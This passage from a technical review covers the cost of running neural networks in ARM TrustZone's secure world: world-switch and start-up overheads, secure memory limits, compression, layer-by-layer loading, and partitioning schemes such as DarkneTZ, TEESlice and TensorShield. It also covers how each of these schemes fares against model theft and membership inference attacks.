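Switching worlds is slow compared with an ordinary function call but fast compared with most image classification. On a Raspberry Pi 3B running at full speed, Amacher and Schiavoni measured 110 microseconds to enter the secure world and 47 to return, or 157 for a round trip. VanNostrand and colleagues measured an average of 75.1 microseconds per switch on the same type of board, which gives a similar round trip of about 150. These times include running code in the client's library and in OP-TEE, as well as the monitor's work.

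In a separate test, Amacher and Schiavoni found that calling an empty function in an already loaded trusted application took 1.31 milliseconds, about eight times as long as their round trip. They do not explain the difference. The board is also much slower than a current phone, so both figures are only a rough guide to call times on new hardware.

Moving the data can take longer than the switch. Amacher and Schiavoni found that code in the secure world needed about 0.01 microseconds to access one byte of either world's memory. Reading a 150-kilobyte photo one byte at a time would take 1.5 milliseconds, ten times as long as the round trip. A well-written program copies several bytes at once, so it should be faster.

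Starting the trusted application takes far longer than a round trip between the normal and secure worlds. When Mo and colleagues put enough of a network in TrustZone on their HiKey 960, the processor time for a single classification rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. They attribute most of the increase to creating the trusted application, loading its libraries and allocating secure memory for the first time. Later classifications did not take this extra time as long as the model stayed loaded. Half a second would be enough for about 3,000 round trips on the Raspberry Pi. Mo and colleagues therefore advise loading the trusted application before the user needs it.

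Language models need more setup. Wang and colleagues found that the software for running Llama-3-8B took 2.3 seconds to initialise on an Orange Pi 5 Plus board, before loading any weights. They reduced this time by saving an encrypted copy of the initialised state and restoring it for each request.

### When a network crosses at every layer

VanNostrand and colleagues estimated how much time repeated switches would add to LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Their version has 11 layers and takes 8.23 milliseconds to classify an image in the normal world of a Raspberry Pi 3B. If the entire network ran in one call, the two switches would add 0.15 milliseconds, or about 2 percent.

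Now suppose that secure memory has room for only one layer at a time. The client passes in the encrypted weights for the first layer. The trusted application decrypts them, computes the layer, keeps the activations and discards the weights. It then returns to the client, which passes in the next layer. Each layer needs one switch in and one switch out:

11 layers × 2 switches × 75.1 microseconds = 1.65 milliseconds

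The switches now add 20 percent to the original time. If each call instead took the 1.31 milliseconds that Amacher and Schiavoni measured for an empty function, the calls would take 14.4 milliseconds in total, longer than the classification itself.

The switching time depends on the number of layers, not on how much work each one does. Switching would take 16.5 milliseconds for a network with 110 equally small layers and 1.65 milliseconds for one with 11 much larger layers. In this example, the activations stay in secure memory. If alternate layers ran in the normal world, the two sides would also have to copy the activations at each crossing.

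VanNostrand and colleagues put the total overhead for LeNet at 33.05 milliseconds, four times the original running time. Almost all of it is decryption, which they appear to have overestimated. They measured 163.7 nanoseconds to decrypt one block of data, but multiplied this by the model's 191,790 bytes, as if each block were a single byte. AES, the usual cipher, uses 16-byte blocks. If theirs were that size, decryption would take about 2 milliseconds and the total overhead would be about 3.6 milliseconds, or 44 percent of the original running time.

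Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*, measured a similar scheme for training instead of classification. They trained a three-layer network on 3,000 images of digits, again on a Raspberry Pi 3B. Training it entirely in the secure world took 11 to 13 percent longer than in the normal world. When they kept only one layer in the trusted application and the others in OP-TEE's secure storage, training took 15 to 22 times as long as with the whole network loaded in the secure world.

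Swapping layers raised peak memory use from 3.25 to 4.51 megabytes with batches of 100 images, because each transfer needed a temporary buffer at least as large as the layer. Most of the delay came from writing layers back to storage, which was much slower than reading them. Classification never changes the weights, so it would avoid those writes and should slow down much less.

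## How small is secure memory, and can a whole model run in it?

TrustZone's secure world typically has 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, according to Moon and colleagues. Some small models can run entirely within it, but most well-known image classifiers are too large unless developers compress them, load them in pieces or get the device's manufacturer to reserve more memory.

### Who sets the limit

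The HiKey 960 board that Mo and colleagues tested has 4 gigabytes of memory, of which 16 mebibytes (MiB) are secure. The trusted operating system uses 2 MiB, leaving 14 MiB (14.7 megabytes) for trusted applications. Other boards and software versions differ. VanNostrand and colleagues put the limit at roughly 7 megabytes for OP-TEE in 2019, and OP-TEE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example with 30 megabytes.

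These limits are mostly software settings. A manufacturer adapting OP-TEE to a new board sets the starting address and size of secure memory in a configuration file, as TrustedFirmware's *porting guidelines* explain. The firmware must be set to the same size. The Apache Software Foundation's instructions for an emulated board show how to raise it from 15 to 31 MiB by changing one number in the firmware and another in OP-TEE. On Nvidia's Jetson boards the default is 16 megabytes. An answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What are the maximal heap size and stack size for Trusted Applications* suggests that 128 or 256 megabytes may work but that 13 gigabytes is unlikely to. Huawei's Kunpeng servers also use TrustZone, and Kunpeng's *Secure Memory Configuration* page gives a maximum of 512 gigabytes.

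Developers also have to set a trusted application's memory size when they build it. OP-TEE's typical settings are 32 kilobytes for data and 2 kilobytes for the stack, which holds temporary values. Neural networks need far more. Mo and colleagues' trusted application occupied 11.1 MiB regardless of how many layers it held, because OP-TEE allocated the full amount when the application started.

An app developer cannot change the size of secure memory on a customer's phone, because doing so requires a new build of the phone's most privileged software, which only the manufacturer can sign.

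### Why manufacturers keep it small

Android cannot use memory reserved for the secure world. The HiKey 960 reserves 0.4 percent of its memory, which few users would notice. Reserving 8 gigabytes for a language model would take all the memory in many phones. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for running language models on phones, notes that a permanent reservation of that size significantly slows ordinary apps. FlexServe and TZ-LLM, a design by Wang and colleagues, therefore enlarge secure memory while the device is running. A later section covers this approach.

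The secure world's original jobs also need little space. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* that it was meant to hold data such as fingerprints and cryptographic keys. A 256-bit key takes 32 bytes. Software that controls playback of protected films also works largely with keys and licences.

On some chips the limit comes from the hardware. STMicroelectronics warns that its STM32MP15 processors do not encrypt data in the main memory chips, so running OP-TEE there is not fully secure. The alternative is 256 kilobytes of secure memory inside the processor. OP-TEE does not fit in that, so it has to move pages of memory in and out as it needs them. Paging would suit a neural network badly because a typical network uses nearly all its weights for every input, so the whole model would have to pass through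 those 256 kilobytes each time.

### What a model needs

Suppose the last layer of an image classifier takes 4,096 numbers and produces a score for each of 1,000 categories. It has one weight for every pair of input and output:

4,096 × 1,000 = 4,096,000 weights

At 32 bits (4 bytes) per weight, this one layer takes 16.4 megabytes, more than the HiKey 960 allows for all trusted applications together. At 8 bits per weight it takes 4.1 megabytes and fits.

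Whole models are larger. The table compares the board's 14.7 megabytes with the size of the weights in six classifiers that Mo and colleagues tested and in one language model.

| Model | Size of weights | Multiple of the allowance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny Darknet | 4 MB | 0.3 |
| Darknet Reference | 28 MB | 1.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 66 MB | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 87 MB | 5.9 |
| Extraction | 90 MB | 6.1 |
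| Darknet-53-448 | 159 MB | 10.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, at 8 bits per weight | 8 GB | about 540 |

Only Tiny Darknet's weights would fit, and a running model also needs memory for its activations, which can take several megabytes. An early layer of an image classifier might produce 64 grids of 112 by 112 numbers, which is 3.2 megabytes at 32 bits each. Many programs also copy a layer's input into a temporary matrix, because processors multiply matrices efficiently. If the layer processes 3-by-3 patches of its input, most numbers appear in nine patches, so the temporary matrix is about nine times as large as the input.

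Xie and colleagues calculated the total memory needed to run three models, counting the weights, the intermediate results and the memory that OP-TEE itself uses. ResNet-18 has 44 megabytes of weights and needs 144.5 megabytes in total. Darknet Reference has 28 megabytes of weights and needs 93.6. MobileNet, a network designed for phones, has only 17 megabytes of weights but needs 133.1. The size of a model's file is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will fit in secure memory.

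The total depends on the software as well as the model. VanNostrand and colleagues cite 630 megabytes for MobileNet-v2, a later version of the same design, measured with different software. Much of the reduction in memory comes from reusing buffers. In a simple network, each layer needs only the previous layer's output, so a program can free a set of activations once the next layer has read them. Software that allocates separate memory for every layer at the start, as in Xie and colleagues' calculation, needs much more.

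### Models small enough to fit

Some useful models are tiny. *Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020) protects a 49-kilobyte network that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "left". Its first layer scans a picture of the sound's frequencies, and its second turns the result into scores.

This model would fit in the secure world of almost any phone, but Offline Model Guard runs it in the normal world, out of concern that every extra trusted application gives attackers another way into the secure world. It uses SANCTUARY, an earlier research system that creates a protected area in the normal world. SANCTUARY takes one processor core away from Linux and sets the address space controller so that only this core can use a certain block of memory. It then starts a small separate operating system on the core to run the model. The secure world's fixed memory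 allowance does not apply to this block, and the design has no built-in limit of its own.

SANCTUARY uses remote attestation to show the vendor and the user which program it has loaded. The vendor then sends the encrypted model and its key separately, so it can refuse to send the key again if a customer's licence expires. Between requests, SANCTUARY returns the core to Linux while the memory stays locked.

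Bayerl and colleagues tested the system on 100 one-second recordings. Processing all of them took 387 milliseconds with protection and 379 without, and accuracy was 75 percent in both cases. Those times exclude fetching sound from the microphone through the secure world, which adds a switch of about 0.3 milliseconds, a negligible delay for speech. The test shows that the isolation itself adds very little processing time, but it provides almost no evidence about large models.

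A larger model may fit after compression. The simplest method is quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the weights to a quarter of their size, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

*TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) runs a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, in OP-TEE. The model, DeiT-Small, has 82.66 megabytes of weights. To shrink it, TEE-X uses quantisation and also replaces each large matrix of weights with the product of two thinner ones. For example, a 384 by 1,536 matrix has 589,824 weights, while two replacements measuring 384 by 154 and 154 by 1,536 have 295,680 in total, about half as many. A smaller middle dimension saves more memory, but the product then matches the original matrix less closely.

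To decide how large each layer's matrices should be, the researchers added random noise to one layer at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They gave the most sensitive layers larger matrices. They then trained the compressed network to imitate the original, storing most of its weights at 4 bits each. Adjusting the budget for sensitivity worked better than giving every layer the same budget. At one setting, it reached 96.40 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.55 percent for equal budgets.

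The table shows two versions of DeiT-Small on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories.

| Version | Weights | Peak memory in the TEE | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, outside the TEE | 82.66 MB | None | 97.29% |
| Moderately compressed | 3.48 MB | 21.91 MB | 96.48% |
| Heavily compressed | 1.75 MB | 10.13 MB | 94.64% |

The moderately compressed version, with 3.48 megabytes of weights, would not fit in the HiKey 960's secure memory even with careful reuse of buffers, but the heavily compressed one would. Compression also reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a 4.63-megabyte version scored 76.44 percent, compared with 79.72 percent for the original.

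The moderately compressed model took 1.08 seconds per image on one core of a Jetson AGX Xavier board, compared with 4.43 seconds for the unoptimised original model in the TEE. Much of the gain came from instructions that process four numbers at once, which OP-TEE supports only if the manufacturer turns on an option when building it. These instructions alone cut the original model's time to 1.80 seconds.

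Wilson and colleagues describe the result as comparable to that of the board's graphics processor, which took 1.02 seconds. That baseline looks weak, because a graphics processor of this class should run DeiT-Small in a small fraction of a second. The software may have been poorly tuned, or the time may have included setup. Their implementation passes the weights through shared memory, so a product would have to encrypt them first.

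### Loading a model in pieces

If a model does not fit in secure memory, a trusted application can load and run it one layer at a time, as in the LeNet example in the previous section. Peak memory then depends on the largest layer instead of the whole network. VanNostrand and colleagues also proposed two ways to handle a layer that is still too large, but did not estimate the delay for either.

One of their proposals is to slice the layer. Each output has its own set of weights, so the application can compute a few outputs at a time. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it could load the weights for 100 outputs, which take 1.6 megabytes at 32 bits, and repeat this ten times. If it computed one output at a time, it would need only 16 kilobytes of weights at once. But slicing gives up the efficiency of multiplying large matrices, and every slice needs all 4,096 inputs. If the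 inputs are too large for secure memory, the application has to encrypt some of them, store them outside and decrypt them again for every slice.

The other proposal is to divide the later layers into separate branches, each of which uses only part of the previous layer's output. Each branch needs fewer weights and inputs at once. However, the vendor would have to design and train the network that way from the start, so this does not help with an existing model.

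Swapping layers can also save less memory than expected. In training experiments by Liu and colleagues, it raised peak memory use and cut the average only from 2.69 to 1.67 megabytes. The method was poorly suited to their network because the first layer held 95 percent of the weights. Training on batches of 50 images instead of 100, with the whole network loaded, reduced the peak from 3.25 to 2.26 megabytes and added little time.

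The larger problem is that the application must load and decrypt the whole model again for every input. At the decryption speed VanNostrand and colleagues measured, again assuming 16-byte blocks, ResNet-50's 87 megabytes would take about 0.9 seconds to decrypt for each photo, before any computation. An 8-gigabyte language model generally uses all its weights for each word or part of a word it writes, so each would take about 80 seconds at the same speed. Newer phones decrypt faster, but they would still have to read gigabytes from storage each time. An app with many photos to label could load each layer once and apply it to all of them, but it would then need room for every photo's activations.

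*PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021) trains a model one layer at a time. It is a system for federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model on their own data and send updates, but not the data, to a server. The updates can still reveal something about the data, so PPFL keeps training inside a TEE. Training needs more memory than classification because the program must also calculate how to change each weight. PPFL trains each layer until it stops improving and then moves on to the next, so the TEE never has to train the whole network at once. This suits training better than repeated swapping because each layer stays in place for many rounds.

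### Reserving enough memory in advance

Xie and colleagues rebuilt OP-TEE with enough secure memory for the whole model. Their system, Smart-Zone, calculates how much a model needs and sets the size accordingly. It also adjusts the amount of shared memory, because loading the weights through a small buffer takes many calls. If the shared and secure ranges overlap by mistake, the secure setting takes priority, so the normal world cannot read the overlap.

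Calls to a trusted application in OP-TEE take longer as secure memory grows, because OP-TEE discards and rebuilds the application's page tables on every call. A call took 1.97 milliseconds with 16 megabytes of secure memory and 57.1 milliseconds with 500 megabytes. Smart-Zone builds the tables once, when the client opens its session, which cut the call time to 0.14 milliseconds at any memory size. The change assumes that only one trusted application is running, because OP-TEE rebuilt the tables partly to stop threads from blocking one another.

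On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, Smart-Zone took 18.7 seconds to classify one image with all of ResNet-18 running in the secure world. A version that protected only the last layer took 52.8 seconds, but it lacked Smart-Zone's faster compiler settings and better mathematics library. Xie and colleagues credit those two changes with making inference in the TEE 3.13 times as fast, so the gap does not show that protecting the whole model is faster. A fairer comparison is with the same optimised code in the normal world, against which running Darknet Reference in the secure world used 7.5 percent more energy per image.

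The memory use is harder to avoid. ResNet-18 would permanently take 14 percent of that board's 1 gigabyte. A company selling a camera that runs one model all day might accept this, but a phone maker could hardly set aside that much memory for every app with a model to protect. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also review a system called Smartzone that allocates secure memory on demand, uses several threads and supports language models.

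### Microcontrollers

Sensors and small appliances have much less memory, but their models are smaller too. In *IP Protection in TinyML*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested seven models on a board with 256 kilobytes of working memory and 512 kilobytes of internal flash storage. The models recognise spoken keywords, unusual machine sounds, people in view and simple images. They take up 145 to 420 kilobytes of storage and use 11 to 120 kilobytes of working memory when running.

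The STML system keeps as much of the model as possible in internal flash and stores the rest, encrypted, on a memory card. It runs the model one layer at a time and, if there is room, loads the next layer while computing the current one. It also adjusts how memory is divided between the secure and normal worlds as the device runs. When a more urgent task in the normal world needs space, STML encrypts some of the secure world's data, moves it to the card and frees the memory. It restores the data before the model continues.

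When a model fitted in the secure world, protection added 0.0026 percent to its running time on average. When the model did not fit and each world had a fixed half of the memory, the average slowdown was 15 percent. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that their full system reduced the overhead by 40 percent. Part of that reduction came from shrinking the models within set accuracy limits, not only from better memory management. Loading layers in advance mattered most, and inference took 1.5 times as long without it.

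### What a vendor gains and gives up

Running the whole model inside a TEE hides the weights and every intermediate result, which leaves the attacker with black-box access. Wilson and colleagues illustrate the difference with adversarial examples against DeiT-Base, a larger relative of DeiT-Small. A white-box attack succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, while a black-box attack had a lower but still high success rate of 60 percent. Because the two attacks use different methods, the gap is only a rough measure of what hiding the weights achieves.

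The secure world itself slows computation only slightly if the model fits. Most of the lost speed comes from poorly optimised code and from not using the phone's accelerator. Vendors also have less choice of model. Smart-Zone's small library supports common kinds of layers, and a separate tool converts models from other software, but a new design may need new code. TEE-X's compression method requires a long training run, and the researchers made 300 passes through the ImageNet training images.

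The code that runs the model also becomes part of the trusted computing base. Xie and colleagues kept this addition to 3,365 lines, while Darknet, the general-purpose library they compared it with, has 31,438. OP-TEE already has about 243,000 lines, so the increase is modest on a phone or a small computer.

The increase matters more on a microcontroller, where the secure world has little other code. In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out that a flaw in the inference code could expose everything else there, including stored keys and the software that installs updates. They also consider full models generally impractical in these secure worlds, which they say have only tens of kilobytes of working memory.

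VECODI keeps the inference code out of the secure world. A small secure program decrypts the model into memory that the normal world cannot read. To run the model, the secure program turns off interrupts, makes that memory non-secure and starts the inference code in the normal world. When the code finishes, the secure program locks the memory again. Because interrupts are off and the chip has only one core, no other software can run and read the weights in the meantime. Kiri and colleagues report that this makes the trusted computing base 95.64 percent smaller than in earlier designs and adds 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 percent, to the running time. One inference therefore takes more than a second, during which the device cannot respond to any other event.

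## If only some layers fit, which should be protected?

A vendor whose model is too large for secure memory can keep part of it there and run the rest in the normal world, which is called partitioning. The part outside can also use the phone's graphics processor (GPU), which the secure world normally cannot. But an attacker can read every weight outside, so partitioning works only if those weights are of little use without the hidden ones. Early tests suggested that hiding a single layer was enough, but in 2023 a stronger attack defeated that design and four others.

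### Five ways to divide a model

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, reviewed 15 papers on splitting models between a TEE and a GPU. Ten of the papers aimed to protect a model on a user's device under comparable assumptions, and they used five different rules among them for choosing what to hide.

| What stays in the TEE | Example | Reason for the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
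| Last layers | DarkneTZ | They hold the most information about the task and the training data |
| First layers | Serdab | They are closest to the input and reveal the most about it |
| Randomly chosen middle layers | SOTER | The attacker's copy has gaps at unpredictable depths |
| Largest weights | Magnitude | They tend to affect the output most |
| Non-linear steps | ShadowNet | They are cheap to compute, and the TEE can disguise the weights used elsewhere |

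The first two rules both rest on the observation that a network's first layers learn general features, such as the colours in an image, while its last layers learn features specific to the task, such as whose face it shows. Mo and colleagues, who built DarkneTZ, cite earlier research showing this. The output of the first layers still resembles the input, so hiding those layers makes sense when the secret is a user's photo on somebody else's server. On a phone, the user already has the photo and the secret belongs to the vendor, which is a reason to hide the last layers instead.

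ShadowNet runs a network's non-linear steps in the TEE and sends the linear steps outside with their weights disguised. A linear step multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A non-linear step applies a fixed rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero, and usually has no weights to steal. ShadowNet keeps the non-linear steps in the TEE because they make up only about 1.5 percent of a typical network's computation, according to a figure that Zhang and colleagues cite.

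The rules also differ in how often the computation has to switch worlds. If the hidden layers are all at the end of the network, the app makes one call to the secure world for each input. If they are scattered, it has to make a call and copy activations for each separate group of them.

### DarkneTZ and the last layer

Mo and colleagues designed DarkneTZ mainly to prevent membership inference, which identifies training records. They attacked three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-7 and a 110-layer ResNet, using versions trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, and on ImageNet Tiny, which has 200 categories. They measured speed, memory and power on the HiKey 960 board and ran the attacks on a separate computer.

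Their attacker had white-box access. For each image, the attack collected the activations of every visible layer, the model's output, its error on that image, and the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the error. A second neural network used this information to decide whether the image was in the model's training set. For CIFAR-100, the attacker trained this second network on 25,000 images from the model's training set and 5,000 from outside it. The researchers tested it on 5,000 other images of each kind.

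The table gives the attack's precision, which is the share of images labelled as training images that really were. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Training data | Model | No protection | Output layer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-7 | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 88.3% | 50.6% |
| ImageNet Tiny | AlexNet | 56.7% | 50.0% |
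| ImageNet Tiny | VGG-7 | 54.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet Tiny | ResNet | 54.6% | 50.2% |

Hiding the last layer reduced the membership inference attack to guessing, while hiding the first layers made no significant difference. The evidence comes almost entirely from CIFAR-100, since the attack on the ImageNet Tiny models barely beat guessing even without protection. Membership inference works best on models that have memorised their training data. AlexNet classified 97.0 percent of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly but only 43.9 percent of new ones. On ImageNet Tiny the two figures were much closer, at 40.3 and 31.5 percent.

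The researchers also tried leaving every layer exposed and using the secure world only to cut down the final output. Releasing only the most likely category and its score, or a ranking of categories without scores, also brought the attack down to about 50 percent.

Hiding the last layer added about 3 percent to the processor time for a classification. For six larger models trained on the full ImageNet collection, it added less than 2 percent. For training, the paper reports an overhead of up to 10 percent when the secure world holds as many layers as it can. For a single classification, filling the secure world raised processor time by up to ten times, mostly because of the one-time start-up cost described earlier.

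DarkneTZ's tests covered membership inference but not model theft. In the timing tests, the "last layer" was the softmax step, which turns raw scores into probabilities, and the cost function, which measures the model's error. Neither has learned weights, so the setup with 3 percent overhead appears to leave every weight in the normal world, where an attacker could copy them all and add the two standard formulas.

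### Filling the gaps with a public model

Zhang and colleagues tested one design from each of the five groups, using the settings from the original papers. Where DarkneTZ allowed a choice, they hid the final classification layer, which has weights.

Their attack takes advantage of how companies often build models. Training a network from nothing is expensive, so a company may download a public one and continue training it on private data, which is called fine-tuning. The attacker can download the same public model, or a similar one, and use its layers in place of the hidden ones:

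1. The attacker works out the network's structure from the exposed layers and the outputs, then finds a public model with the same or an equivalent structure.
2. The attacker copies the exposed private weights into the public model. The public weights stay wherever the private ones are hidden.
3. The attacker sends inputs to the protected app, records the labels it returns, and trains the combined model on them. This produces the surrogate model.
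4. For membership inference, the attacker runs a record through the surrogate and uses its confidence scores to judge whether the record was in the original training data.

The researchers limited the attacker's queries to less than 1 percent of the training set, or fewer than 500 images for CIFAR-100. So few can be enough because the combined model already has most of the right weights, and the borrowed weights are often close to the ones they replace.

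They ran the attack on three networks, each trained on four datasets, and compared the results with two extremes. In one, the attacker had all the weights. In the other, the black-box case, the whole model was in the TEE, so the attacker had only the public model and the queries. The table shows the results for ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100. The last column gives the surrogate's accuracy as a multiple of the black-box result, averaged over all 12 cases.

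| What stays in the TEE | Surrogate's accuracy | Membership inference accuracy | Average multiple of black-box accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 81.6% | 82.8% | 4.28 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 70.1% | 81.1% | 3.92 |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 78.0% | 82.9% | 4.03 |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 74.8% | 67.6% | 3.91 |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 79.3% | 76.3% | 3.76 |
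| Non-linear steps (ShadowNet) | 78.5% | 83.7% | 4.28 |
| Whole model | 15.4% | 50.0% | 1.00 |

All five designs were much closer to no protection than to full protection. ShadowNet did worst on average, because the attacker could use the public model to undo most of its disguise.

The DarkneTZ row also weakens the earlier finding on membership inference. Mo and colleagues' attacker could not see the confidence scores, which stayed in the secure world, but Zhang and colleagues' attacker got substitute scores from the surrogate, most of whose layers had started as copies of layers trained on the private data. This attack's success on DarkneTZ ranged from 53 percent for one network trained on faces to the 81 percent in the table.

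The multiples in the last column would be smaller if the attacker could send far more than 500 queries, as a phone's owner may be able to do, because black-box attacks improve with more queries. The multiples also depend on the task. On UTKFace, a collection of face photos, the black-box attacker already reached 45 to 49 percent accuracy, so even full white-box access could only about double the score. Still, exposing the weights gave the attacker a large advantage in nearly every case. In a larger set of experiments reported later in *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), surrogates built from partly protected models were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the black-box ones, compared with 4.57 times when the model had no protection.

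### How much would have to go inside

The obvious remedy is to hide more of the model, so Zhang and colleagues enlarged the protected part in steps until their attack did no better than it did against a fully hidden model. They left out ShadowNet because the size of its protected part can't be adjusted. The table shows how much of the computation had to run in the TEE to reach that point, averaged over the 12 cases.

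| Rule | To prevent theft | To prevent membership inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last layers | 82% | 17% |
| First layers | 95% | 68% |
| Largest weights | 91% | 56% |
| Random layers | 95% | 42% |

Defending against membership inference took the least computation when the last layers were protected, which supports Mo and colleagues' choice for that purpose. But protecting one layer was often not enough, as the layers that needed protection accounted for 3 to 24 percent of the computation. Preventing theft usually required hiding nearly the whole model, which removes most of the benefit of partitioning.

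The amount of computation that needs protection also varies around these averages in ways a vendor could not easily predict. With the last-layer rule, AlexNet needed all of its computation in the TEE when trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but only 39 percent when trained on UTKFace or on STL10, another set of photos. The researchers found no formula for the right amount, so a vendor would have to simulate the attacks for each new model, and again after retraining it.

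### TEESlice divides the model before training

Zhang and colleagues blame these failures on training the model before choosing which layers to protect. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public image classifier to recognise plant diseases. Training adjusts weights throughout the network, so every layer ends up containing some information from the company's photos, and any layer left outside the TEE exposes part of it.

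Their own design, TEESlice, divides the model before training it on the company's data. It keeps the public network's weights fixed as a "backbone" and adds small private layers, called slices, which are the only parts trained on that data. The weights outside the TEE are therefore ones anyone could already download.

A slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds its result into another, at most two layers further on. Each slice is about one eighteenth the size of the backbone layer it works alongside. TEESlice begins with slices between all such pairs of layers, which is too many for a TEE, and gives each slice a number that scales its output. Training adjusts these numbers along with the weights, and penalises complexity as well as errors. TEESlice then repeatedly removes the slices with the smallest numbers and retrains the rest, pausing removal whenever accuracy falls more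 than 1 percent below that of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

When the finished model runs, the TEE computes the slices and the backbone's non-linear steps, while the GPU computes the backbone's linear steps. The activations passing between the TEE and the GPU also need protection, because an attacker who saw enough of a slice's inputs and outputs could work out its weights. The TEE adds secret random numbers to the activations before sending them to the GPU, then removes their effect from the results. It can also check occasionally that the GPU has computed correctly.

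Against the same attack, surrogates of TEESlice models were on average 1.23 times as accurate as the black-box ones, and membership inference did no better than guessing. TEESlice ran an average of 5 percent of the computation in the TEE, ranging from 0.3 to 12.5 percent. The gap from full protection was larger for a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, where the surrogate reached 31 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the black-box attack. But when the researchers gave both attackers up to 30,000 queries, they found no statistically significant difference.

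The paper reports no loss of accuracy, which is true on average but not for every model. Excluding AlexNet, which gained from using a larger network as its backbone, the average relative loss was 0.34 percent. ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9 to 76.8 percent, a relative loss of about 4 percent, which exceeds the 1 percent target. An earlier system, eNNclave, also used public layers outside the TEE but put all its private training into the last layer, and Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy loss of 34 percent. Evidently, these tasks needed private adjustments at several depths in addition to a public network's general features.

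The speed measurements come from a desktop computer with Intel's SGX and an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card.

| Setup | Images per second |
| --- | --- |
| Whole model in the TEE | 1.6 to 7.7 |
| TEESlice | 41 to 86 |
| Whole model on the GPU, unprotected | 103 to 495 |

A phone would probably gain less. GPU computation took only 3 percent of TEESlice's running time, but a phone's GPU is much slower than a desktop card. Moving data between the TEE and the GPU took another 36 percent. On TrustZone, each non-linear step in the backbone would also require a switch into the secure world and back. Researchers measured 150 microseconds per round trip on a Raspberry Pi. ResNet18 has 17 steps that replace negative numbers with zero, so at that speed the switches would add about 2.6 milliseconds. Copying the activations could easily take longer.

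The main practical objection to TEESlice is that it cannot protect a finished model. The vendor has to rebuild the model around a public backbone and retrain it. In the experiments this took no longer than training the original, but a vendor with a working product would have to pay for training twice and test the new version. The method also requires a suitable public model, and a company that trained its entire network privately has no public part to leave outside the TEE.

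### Protecting a finished model

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, try to avoid retraining by choosing the hidden parts more carefully. They work with tensors, which here are blocks of weights smaller than a layer, and give each one a score:

criticality = contribution to learning × (1 − similarity to the public model)

The first factor measures how much the changes to the tensor's weights during training reduced the model's errors, averaged over the number of weights so that large tensors do not automatically score highest. The second compares maps showing which parts of an image the private and public models respond to at that tensor. If the maps match, the attacker can get the same ability from the public model, so there is little point in hiding the tensor.

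TensorShield then hides the highest-scoring tensors, simulates a theft, and hides more tensors until the simulated thief does almost no better than against a fully hidden model. To save time, it measures how quickly the thief's surrogate model learns over at most 20 rounds of training, instead of the usual 100. To prevent membership inference, it also masks activations that differ noticeably between training images and other images.

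For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, hiding about 8 percent of the weights protected the model nearly as well as hiding all of them. At 32 bits per weight, that is roughly 3.5 megabytes, which would fit in the HiKey 960's normal secure memory, although the tests used an enlarged secure memory of 64 megabytes. Hiding the last four layers, which contain more than 85 percent of the weights, did not protect the model. Some of the tensors that an attacker could not easily replace were near the start of the network.

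TensorShield also chooses where to run each protected tensor. On the HiKey 960, the CPU in the secure world was faster for the small CIFAR-100 images, and the GPU, using disguised weights, was faster for larger ones. With TensorShield, ResNet18 took 0.12 seconds for a small image and 0.86 seconds for a 224-by-224-pixel image, compared with 0.30 and 3.82 seconds when the whole model ran in the TEE. The paper's headline speedup of up to 25 times is relative to a slower design that disguises every linear layer.

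TensorShield's security result is less certain than TEESlice's because its evaluation relies on Knockoff Nets, the same attack it uses to decide which tensors to hide. A different attack might find something useful in the exposed 92 percent of the weights, which the vendor trained on private data. TEESlice avoids this risk by leaving only public weights outside the TEE. TensorShield's advantage is that a vendor can apply it to an existing model, and it may be good enough where the alternative is no protection.

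Other designs alter the exposed part so that it works badly by itself. Huang and colleagues describe MirrorNet, which runs a weakened network in the normal world and a small companion network in the TEE that corrects its answers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a related design, TBNet, which has two branches. Another, NNSplitter, keeps only 0.002 percent of the weights in the TEE, yet according to Huang and colleagues this reduces an unauthorised user's accuracy to 10 percent. At that accuracy, a thief cannot usefully run the exposed part unmodified. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest also testing such designs against a thief who tries to repair the exposed part using a public model and some queries.

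### Small devices and language models

Partitioning is less attractive on microcontrollers, even though their secure memory is especially small. Kiri and colleagues point out that the secure world needs a full copy of the inference software to run even one layer, which enlarges the trusted computing base. Hiding many scattered pieces of the model also makes the processor stall each time it switches between the normal and secure worlds, and these chips are already slow.

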